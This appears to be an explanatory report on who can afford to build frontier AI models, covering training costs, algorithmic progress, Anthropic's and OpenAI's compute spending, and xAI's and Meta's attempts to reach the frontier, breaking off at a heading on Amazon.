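# Who can build frontier AI models: capital, talent and the barriers facing Chinese labs

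## Why frontier models were expected to stay with a few companies

A frontier model is one of the few most capable AI models in the world at a given date. At the end of 2026 the leading labs, which set the frontier, were three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A follower is a developer that reaches a level of capability after they do. The closest followers include Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai. These companies have far less money and fewer advanced chips than the leaders, but have still come within months of them. Many release open-weight models, whose parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) anyone can download and run. Their progress is hard to reconcile with the view, common in 2023 and 2024, that the price of chips and the competition for researchers would leave the frontier to a handful of very rich companies.

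### How developers make a model, and what each stage costs

Development begins with pretraining. The developer feeds an enormous body of text through a neural network, and a training program adjusts the network's parameters until it predicts the next piece of text well. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The computing power used to develop or run models is called compute, and analysts measure it in operations, chip-hours or chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed.

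Post-training turns the text predictor into something people can use. Developers train it on good example answers, then give it tasks in mathematics, programming or conversation and reward successful attempts. This second step, called reinforcement learning, leaves chips idle more often than pretraining does, because the model must generate its attempts before they can be graded. The final training run consists of the released model's pretraining and post-training.

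Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. That is equivalent to 100,000 H100s running for about 100 days and drawing roughly 125 megawatts. The estimate is based on vague public statements by xAI and could be far off.

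Research compute covers the final training run and the work that comes before it: small-scale tests of new ideas, the generation of synthetic training data, failed runs, and models that companies never release. Denain and Wu (2026) examined three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* and found that the final run made up less than a quarter of this spending at each.

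*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that pay for research staff, including shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four well-known models, compared with 47% to 64% for hardware and 2% to 6% for energy. OpenAI listed 25 contributors to GPT-3 in 2020 and 284 to GPT-4 in 2023.

Serving users, the last stage, costs little per answer, and the total cost grows with the number of customers, who normally pay something towards it. Companies have to spend the money for all the earlier stages whether or not they get any customers.

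### The argument for concentration

The argument that only a few companies would build frontier models starts with scaling laws. Experiments at OpenAI and DeepMind between 2020 and 2022 showed that a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers add compute, along with parameters and data. Each further reduction of the same size takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. A developer with much more compute should therefore have the better model, provided that its engineers know how to use it.

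Second, a developer must pay to build a model before it can sell access to it. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes a product with a very high fixed cost and a low cost per use. The average cost of an answer therefore falls with every additional customer, and a newcomer with few customers cannot match the price of a company with many. The initial spending is also larger than the usual cost figures suggest. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run, but that buying the hardware cost $800 million. An established lab uses the same chips for its next model, while a newcomer whose first model disappoints may not have a next model to use them for. Newcomers can reduce this risk by renting chips.

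The company with the best model attracts customers and then investors, and their money buys more compute, which yields the next best model. Vipra and Korinek note that OpenAI, until then mainly a research organisation, began to sell products to finance its computing. Conversations with customers also supply training data, although Vipra and Korinek judged this effect minor compared with the economies of scale.

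Finally, researchers tend to join the companies with the most compute, because they need chips to test their ideas. A newcomer must hire at least some people who already work for the leaders, and few of them will move to a weaker company without a large raise. Good researchers also reduce the compute needed for a given result, which makes them worth more to companies that spend more on compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that early-career pay at OpenAI and Anthropic was about twice that at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

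Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one producer can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They expected one or a few leaders, with intense competition behind the frontier because older and cheaper chips suffice there, more engineers have the necessary skills, and unwritten know-how matters less. Microsoft had reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer to train and run OpenAI's models, but they thought even costs of that order were "not high enough to deter entry for long" at the level of performance that models had reached in 2023. They saw the main barrier as building models that surpassed that level.

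Vipra and Korinek were answering, among others, a Google engineer whose leaked memo of May 2023 claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting protection from rivals. The memo pointed to Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers had trained on ChatGPT's answers. Training a model on the answers or judgements of a more capable one is called distillation. Vipra and Korinek replied with research showing that such imitations did well on common questions but lacked the range of the original. The market has since taken roughly the shape they described. But their forecast concerns how many companies are at the front, and it would hold whether the many competitors behind them trailed by three months or three years.

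### The forecast of billion-dollar runs

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues from Epoch AI and Stanford University estimated how much frontier models cost to train. They used two methods to price the final training runs of 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it appeared.

Their preferred method starts from the purchase price of the chips, servers and network. Hardware loses value as better hardware arrives, and they set the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so that equipment keeps about 72% of its value after one year. They charge a run for the share of value that disappears while it lasts:

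cost per chip ≈ value at the start × (hours of training ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

A $10,000 chip used in a training run for three months thus adds about $800 to its cost, before electricity. By this method, the cost of frontier runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Multiplying chip-hours by cloud rental prices instead gave costs about twice as high on average, but nearly the same growth, a factor of 2.5 a year. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the cost estimate for any single run.

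They also estimated the full development cost, including staff, of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They assumed that the total compute for each model was 1.2 to 4 times that of its final training run. The spending that Denain and Wu examined, which also covers basic research and unreleased models, suggests a higher multiple, so these cost estimates are probably too low.

They extended the trend from GPT-4, which cost $40 million in March 2023, and forecast that a training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They inferred that only the best-funded organisations would be able to pay for frontier models. Rising power needs supported the same conclusion. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), their summary for Epoch AI, put the power required to train Gemini Ultra at 35 megawatts and projected a need for gigawatts by 2029, an extrapolation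 they called naive.

As of July 2026, the most expensive known training run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* that draws on Epoch AI's database. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have made it 18 times as much. But the leading labs now disclose very little about their runs, so more expensive ones may have gone unreported. Compute for frontier language models is still growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A company with that budget can afford a billion-dollar run, but nobody outside the labs can say for certain whether one has taken place.

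### Why following gets cheaper

While the cost of building the newest model rises, the cost of building one as good as last year's falls. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The paper uses a simple model to examine how such declines affect competition.

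An investment of *i* buys an amount of compute *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*), which depends on the hardware of the day. Algorithms turn that compute into performance *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)). Both functions rise over time, so reaching a fixed performance takes less money each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A fixed sum also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. The access effect lets a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual, reproduce what only the largest investor could once do. But the performance effect also raises what the largest investor can achieve, so it stays ahead even as capabilities spread.

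In this model, the leader's advantage shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and more spending can barely improve on that. The basic version also assumes constant budgets, equal access to new methods and no use of other people's models. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption in turn. Leaders raise their spending faster than others and keep discoveries secret, which widens the gap. Some developers publish their models' parameters, which lets anyone use the models without paying to train them.

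How quickly following gets cheaper depends mainly on algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Some of this progress comes from better designs. A mixture of experts, for instance, saves compute by using only part of its parameters for each piece of text. Many policy papers use a factor of three a year. A newer assessment, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, estimates about ten, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The interval is wide because companies rarely disclose training compute and models max out benchmarks too soon to show a long trend. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives higher estimates. It tracks the model that reaches each capability level with the least compute, which is close to what a follower wants to know, but the result depends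 on the averaging method. The factor is 60 with the author's subjective weights and 16 by the median. Prices for using models are also falling quickly, about 13-fold a year since 2023 according to Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), but those are not training costs.

Some of this progress is less available to followers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In small experiments, its advantage over the older LSTM design rose from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as compute increased thirtyfold. If that pattern holds at full scale (the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude), the companies with the most compute benefit most from such inventions. Epoch AI attributes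 much of the rest to better data, some of it written by stronger models. Data of that kind favours followers, because they can use the output of other companies' stronger models.

A follower can also skip experiments that failed elsewhere. It learns from publications, rumours and new employees, or just from seeing that a rival's product works. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs had their own reasoning models. It is unclear how much money this saves. Denain and Wu expected followers to put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not. Epoch AI adds that leaders can also copy followers, especially when followers publish their models, and doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

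### A worked example

Suppose a leading lab releases a model in January after a final training run that cost $1 billion, and its spending per run grows 2.4 times a year. Its next model would cost $1.55 billion if released in July, or $2.4 billion the following January. A follower wants only to match the first model. Hardware gives about 1.3 times more compute per dollar each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and algorithmic progress multiplies that saving. If algorithmic progress is three times a year, the cost of matching the first model falls by a factor of 3.9 (1.3 × 3) in twelve months and about 2 (the square root of 3.9) in six. The last column gives the delay for a follower that always spends a tenth as much as the leader.

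| Algorithmic progress per year | Cost of matching after 6 months | Cost of matching after 12 months | Delay on a tenth of the leader's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | $620 million | $385 million | 15 months |
| 3× | $510 million | $260 million | 12 months |
| 10× | $280 million | $77 million | 8 months |
| 50× | $120 million | $15 million | 5 months |

By Epoch AI's central estimate, matching a year-old model costs 8% of what the original cost and about 3% of what the leader is now spending. The delay grows with the logarithm of the budget gap, so a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget would be only twice as far behind as one with a tenth. A lab with a small budget can therefore stay close behind the leader without any secret technique.

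The follower would also save on experiments. If the leader spent four dollars on other research for each dollar of the final run, and the follower needs only two, then in the 3× row the follower's total cost after a year is about $770 million, or 15% of the leader's original $5 billion rather than 26%.

The example makes catching up look easier than it is in some respects. In it, both sides pay the same price for the same chips, whereas American export controls, which require a licence to supply advanced chips to certain countries, deny Chinese companies that access. The example also omits training time. In Epoch AI's illustration, even a lab that understood a rival's model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own.

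### Training, following and leading

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) presents the strongest version of the opposing view. It argues that large-scale pretraining gives no lasting protection, since open-weight models have reached frontier performance at a small fraction of the cost. If that is true of open-weight models, others can match an existing model cheaply, but it doesn't follow that they could have built that model first. The two camps disagree partly because they treat these separate questions as one.

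A capable model, meaning one that reaches a fixed standard such as GPT-4's, becomes easier to train simply as time passes. Matching the billion-dollar model in the example two years after its release costs about $66 million at the cautious rate of 3×, which many companies and most governments can afford.

It is harder to say who can stay within six or twelve months of the leaders year after year. Because the frontier keeps advancing, a follower that wants to hold its distance has to raise its spending as fast as the leaders do, by a factor of 2.4 a year in the example. One impressive release is weak evidence that a company can do this. There are two measures of the distance. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now, and the forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The two lags are equal while the pace of progress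 is steady but differ when it changes.

The concentration argument is most convincing when applied to who can lead. A leader has no stronger model to distil and can't learn from a rival's success which experiments to skip, so it also pays for the experiments that fail. But this shows only that a leader needs a great deal of money. It doesn't settle whether a newcomer with enough money could take the lead.

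## What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Leading labs rarely publish what they spend, but American law requires detailed accounts from any company that wants to sell shares to the public. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and an amendment with third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, so estimates of its spending rely on court testimony, press reports and the size of its data centres.

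### Anthropic's accounts

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was under $1.2 billion. The quarterly figures below come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, and Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). The compute figures in the first two rows are calculated from the published totals and ratios.

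| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | about $3 billion | about $0.70 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter and then lost $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Total operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and compute accounted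 for 56% of them.

The filing also lists a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Most of that loss reflects the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares, so it is a misleading measure of spending. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in those six months.

At the end of September, Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and could borrow a further $14.8 billion. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, found that even at the end of June, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves among companies other than banks. Nearly all of the money came from investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the capital raised at $141 billion, while Sacra counts about $125 billion. Anthropic has raised most of it since September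 2025: $13 billion that month, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May.

### What the commitment totals count

Anthropic owns few of the chips it uses. It rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which now owns xAI and has leased Anthropic the Colossus 1 data centre. Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026. Many of its rental contracts run for years, so it has agreed to pay far more than it has spent so far.

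October's reports disagreed about how much Anthropic would spend on compute because they added up different contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gave one total for cloud services and another that included leased chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, grouped the contracts by starting date. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, listed the deals in a draft of the filing, including some Anthropic was still negotiating.

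| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda, among others | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion starting between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for cloud services and leased equipment | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud services and leased chips, including over $160 billion of chips through Broadcom and up to $150 billion still under negotiation | Kahn, Parekh |
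| About $800 billion | All compute commitments in the October filing, as a round figure | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the November amendment, including short-term ones and leases that have not begun | Rijo |

The last figure comes from the company itself and replaces the others. "Substantially all" of it is for compute and infrastructure. It is still changing. The commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings.

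Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% ($441 billion) of the $630 billion that Tully examined, and must pay even if it leaves the capacity idle. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the newer total depends on conditions or on rights to terminate, which leaves roughly $680 billion on firmer terms. For example, $34.9 billion of Lambda's contract lapses if Lambda does not secure the lease on its facility.

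Anthropic's $895.4 billion in payments is spread over nearly two decades. The company expects to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, a total of $447.5 billion before 2031, and almost all of the rest by 2045. The $69.8 billion is therefore a better guide than the full sum to what it costs to lead the field today. It is nearly four times what Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026.

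### OpenAI's data centres

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it rents had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that this capacity corresponds to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the power needs of Nvidia's main processors and servers and an assumed mix of chip generations for each year. Compute grew faster than power, about fourfold a year compared with threefold, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI needed roughly 2 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent in 2023 and about 1.1 by the end of 2025.

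Spending provides a check on the conversion from power to chips. OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud compute in 2025. If it averaged about a million H100-equivalents over the year, it paid a little under $2 an hour for each. Epoch AI found that estimates based on plausible rental prices gave broadly the same number of chips as those based on power.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's spending will reach about $29 billion if its fourth quarter only matches its third. OpenAI was also planning for "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that turns out to be 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow about 2.5 times a year. OpenAI still depends on investors for some of this spending. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites reports that the company was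 seeking at least $30 billion to fund it until a stock-market listing in 2027.

### The leading labs' share of the world's compute

Despite this spending, Anthropic and OpenAI used only a minority of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates each lab's share by dividing the compute the lab uses by all the AI compute in operation. Manufacturers had by then sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. New chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running if the delay is three months, or 12 million if it is six. OpenAI's 1.7 million were therefore 11% to 14% of the total in operation.

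The evidence for the other labs is weaker:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Its own figures for data-centre power |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo crediting it with 1.4 gigawatts, and the chips at an Amazon site in Indiana |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | Its two large data centres and some smaller sites |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million in operation | Google's statement that about half its capacity goes to its cloud business |
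| Meta's AI lab | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million, some not yet installed | Third-party estimates of how Meta divides its chips |

Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company. But its cloud business rents much of that to customers, and search, advertising and video recommendations use some of the rest. Part of the cloud capacity runs Google's own Gemini models for businesses, which makes Google DeepMind's share hard to separate. Epoch AI could not tell whether the lab had more compute than OpenAI.

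By these estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's compute, and all five developers together had less than half. Epoch AI calls the figures more tentative than its usual data. They also leave out the chips that Microsoft and other cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Including those chips might add a quarter to each lab's total. Still, only a very large error would change the main result that most AI compute was outside the leading labs and some of it was for rent.

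That may not last. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that together hold 20% of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)<sup>*t*</sup>

The two labs' share doubles when (4/3)<sup>*t*</sup> = 2, which gives *t* = ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years, which Epoch AI rounds to two and a half. After another 2.4 years, the two labs would hold 80%.

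By the time the two labs reach 40% of the world's compute, the total would have grown 14-fold, and the compute left for other developers more than tenfold. But the two labs' own compute would have grown 28-fold, so if a follower only kept its share of the remainder, its compute relative to theirs would have fallen by a factor of nearly three.

The growth rates in the example cannot continue for six years, because the two labs would need more compute than exists. Epoch AI expects the leaders to slow down before that unless the whole industry speeds up. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and it would have to more than double each year for the leaders to keep growing fourfold each year. If the leaders slow down, followers will find it easier to keep pace.

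### How compute and revenue feed each other

Compute brings in revenue most directly when labs use it to serve customers. Usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the company earns more when it has the chips to answer more requests. It bought expensive short-term compute to meet high demand and plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity.

Labs also have to keep spending on research. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are at most six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). A lab that stopped developing new models could expect to lose most of its sales within a year or so. The leaders therefore face the fixed cost that Vipra and Korinek described as a barrier to entry every few months. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's business plan relies on AI speeding up the research itself.

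Revenue pays for compute and attracts outside funding for it. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $80 billion in October 2026. That month, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced a $63 billion transaction to finance chips for Anthropic (Bulusu, 2026, *Major US banks back $63bn facility for Anthropic’s compute usage*). When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, seven of its suppliers invested $26 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026). Anthropic will spend some of that money on compute from those suppliers.

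The cycle can also reverse. In the third quarter Anthropic's compute costs rose 77%, while its revenue rose only 47%. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, and Nolan thinks competition from cheaper rivals may be the reason. Many customers can leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future purchases, a fifth of what Anthropic owed its suppliers over the following year.

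The commitments due before 2031 average about $105 billion a year. If Anthropic keeps earning $1.72 for each dollar of compute, as it did in the third quarter, it would need revenue of about $180 billion a year to meet those commitments, more than twice its October rate. A follower with a weaker but much cheaper model could make that revenue harder to reach, and so reduce what the leader can spend on its next model.

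### How much of this is a cost of entry

These totals greatly overstate the price of building a frontier model if most of Anthropic's compute serves paying customers. That is true of the $895.4 billion, because Anthropic will need much of it only if its sales keep growing.

It is weaker for current spending. Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, and that computing and infrastructure for research and development cost $9.7 billion. These add up to $12.1 billion, but the whole compute bill was $8.9 billion, so at least one of the figures must include other costs. The larger one probably includes researchers' pay. Even if the entire $2.4 billion went on compute, the remaining $6.5 billion of the compute bill, or 73%, didn't go on serving paying customers. Some of that may have paid for answers to people who use Claude for free, but most of it was probably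 research compute.

At the first half's rate, this comes to about $13 billion a year. Applying the same 73% to the third quarter gives $29 billion a year, which is likely too high because Anthropic bought much of that quarter's extra compute to meet demand. A newcomer that wanted to match Anthropic's research would need between $13 billion and $29 billion a year, plus salaries, before it had any customers.

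Anthropic reached the frontier more cheaply. If it raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in October, it had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money since its founding in 2021. Customers paid for most of its other spending, through $37.8 billion of revenue between January 2025 and September 2026. Anthropic had raised at most $33 billion before September 2025, and by then Claude Code had already given it a lead in programming tools.

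A company starting now could not repeat this for $10 billion. Anthropic grew while frontier models were far cheaper to build, and its revenue rose along with its costs. A newcomer would have to fund research at today's costs from other income until it had customers, and it would have to rent chips, whose rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026. Companies with another large business or a very rich owner can sustain losses of $13 billion or more a year, but few others can.

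## xAI, Meta and Amazon: entering with money

Elon Musk, Meta and Amazon can all afford such losses. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and later merged it into his rocket company SpaceX, which now calls the business SpaceXAI. Meta funds its models from advertising, and Amazon from retail and cloud computing. None of the three had a leading lab at the end of 2026, so their results are close to a test of whether money alone is enough to reach the frontier.

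The usual independent measure is the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines a model's results on about ten tests into one score. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the tests on 4 September, partly because models had reached top scores on an old one, and changed more in version 5, published on 27 October. A score of 60 in August therefore can't be compared with one of 50 in November, and only gaps and rankings within one version show which model is better.

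### Colossus and Grok

xAI put much of its money into two data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Together they held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a third of what OpenAI was renting. The campus has grown quickly since. Heffernan (2026), in *Musk and Colossus*, cites an Epoch AI model that put its capital cost at $48.7 billion by September 2026. In late November, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the second site alone held about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as OpenAI had used a year earlier.

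SpaceXAI's Grok models improved fastest in the summer of 2026. Grok 4.5, released in July, was the first that the company trained with Cursor, the maker of a popular programming tool (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Grok 4.6 followed about a month later and scored 61, 5 points more than Grok 4.5 and 23 more than Grok 4.3. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) ranked it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only two Claude models, which scored 63 and 62. xAI had taken three years to reach this position. But Kimi K3, from the much poorer Moonshot AI, finished just behind Grok 4.6 and cost the same $0.84 per task.

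SpaceXAI released the newest Grok model, 4.7, on 21 September, with a larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (SpaceXAI, 2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on legal work and electrical engineering at a fraction of the price. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long command-line tasks, it scored 38%, compared with 58% for Fable 5.1. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published the first results for version 5 of its index. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was sixth with 50. No Grok model was in the top six. SpaceXAI could still have ranked fourth among developers, but at least 8 points behind the leader.

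Even with all its chips, xAI trained its programming model on answers from Anthropic's Claude for months, and some engineers continued through personal accounts after Anthropic cut off access, according to reporting by The Information that 董 summarises in *合计700亿美元！SpaceX先后与Anthropic和谷歌签下大单，“算力租赁”ARR高达260亿美元*.

### Renting Colossus to Anthropic

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 contains about 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what xAI had in Memphis at the end of 2025. If the rent covered only Colossus 1, it would come to about $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, roughly three times what OpenAI paid on average in 2025. The true price is lower because the deal included part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thought Anthropic might be paying a large premium.

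The deal has since grown. Anthropic's October filing gives the rent as about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). At an unchanged price per chip, that would pay for about 740,000 H100-equivalents, or two-fifths of the Memphis total. Google has also signed a lease, for about 110,000 Nvidia processors at $920 million a month from October, according to 董.

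Reports give different reasons why SpaceX rented the chips to a competitor. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, so a slow link or an older type of chip holds up all the others. A separate site can still serve customers or handle smaller training runs. SpaceX told investors that the lease earned money from compute that would otherwise have sat unused, as quoted in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026).

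Neither account suggests that SpaceX has given up on Grok. Musk wrote of the original terms that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", which would make sense if he wanted to be able to take the chips back. Under the October terms, either side can give 90 days' notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other. Grok 4.6 reached its high ranking three months after SpaceX had rented out Colossus 1, which is fairly good evidence that a shortage of chips had not been holding Grok back.

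The lease adds a cost that the concentration argument usually leaves out, which is the rent a company gives up when it trains on its own chips. At full delivery, Anthropic and Google would pay SpaceX about $48 billion a year, close to the modelled cost of building the whole campus, although SpaceX has to pay for electricity and upkeep and the tenants can leave. SpaceXAI gives up that rent on every chip it keeps for Grok. Anthropic can afford to pay so much because it already has the customers. A newcomer with enough money to buy all the chips it wants may therefore still find that they are worth more to the leader.

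The same rent also makes entering the market less risky. While compute is scarce, a newcomer whose first model disappoints can recover much of what it spent on chips by renting them to better-funded labs. SpaceX seems to regard renting out compute as a business in its own right. According to 凤凰网, it forecasts revenue of $300 billion to $500 billion from AI infrastructure once it has 10 gigawatts running.

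### Meta's move from Llama to Muse

Meta had a longer history in the field than xAI, and until 2025 it was best known for its open-weight Llama models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, reran models from 2023 and 2024 on four tests from that period, scaled the results so that the best on each test was 100, and averaged each model's scores. Llama 2, from mid-2023, scored 40, against 76 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A year later Llama 3.1 scored 86, ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo but behind the newer GPT-4o, which scored 96. DeepSeek nearly closed that gap with a score of 94 in December 2024. Cloutier and colleagues regard Llama 4, released in 2025, as a setback for open-weight models generally.

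Meta then moved its frontier work into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, hired researchers on enormous pay packages and promised them more compute than rivals could offer. Money was not the obstacle, since Meta reported capital spending of about $72 billion for 2025 across all its businesses. Roughly half of its AI chips went to its AI lab. Renting that many at the prices OpenAI paid would have cost about $18 billion a year, which is within the estimated range for matching Anthropic's research compute.

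Meta released four versions of Muse Spark in five months, and the fourth took third place on the index on 2 September 2026, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Only Meta's partners could use it at the time. On 12 October Meta introduced Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Neither is open-weight. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reported that Muse Wonder Full scored 56, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53.

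Two weeks later version 5 of the index reversed that order. GPT-6 Astra scored 57, and Muse Wonder Full scored at most 50, because it was outside the top five and no model there scored higher. The models were the same, but the tests had changed. Artificial Analysis now gives 60% of the weight to tests whose questions or answers are private, so that developers cannot train for them, and it added a set of scientific research tasks and a set of programming tasks taken from real projects. The published scores don't show whether Meta had tuned its model to the older public tests or the model is weak at the new kinds of work. Muse Wonder Full still led one of the nine tests, which involves reading long documents.

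The standard Muse Wonder scored 44 on version 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). That is 14 points behind Opus 5.5 and 2 behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also cost $6.95 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27. Meta did much better with cheap models. Its small model Muse Ember, released in November, scored 36 at 14 cents per task. That undercut V4.1 Flash from DeepSeek, one of the Chinese labs best known for low costs, which scored 33 at 60 cents per task.

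### Amazon's Ergo and Mistral

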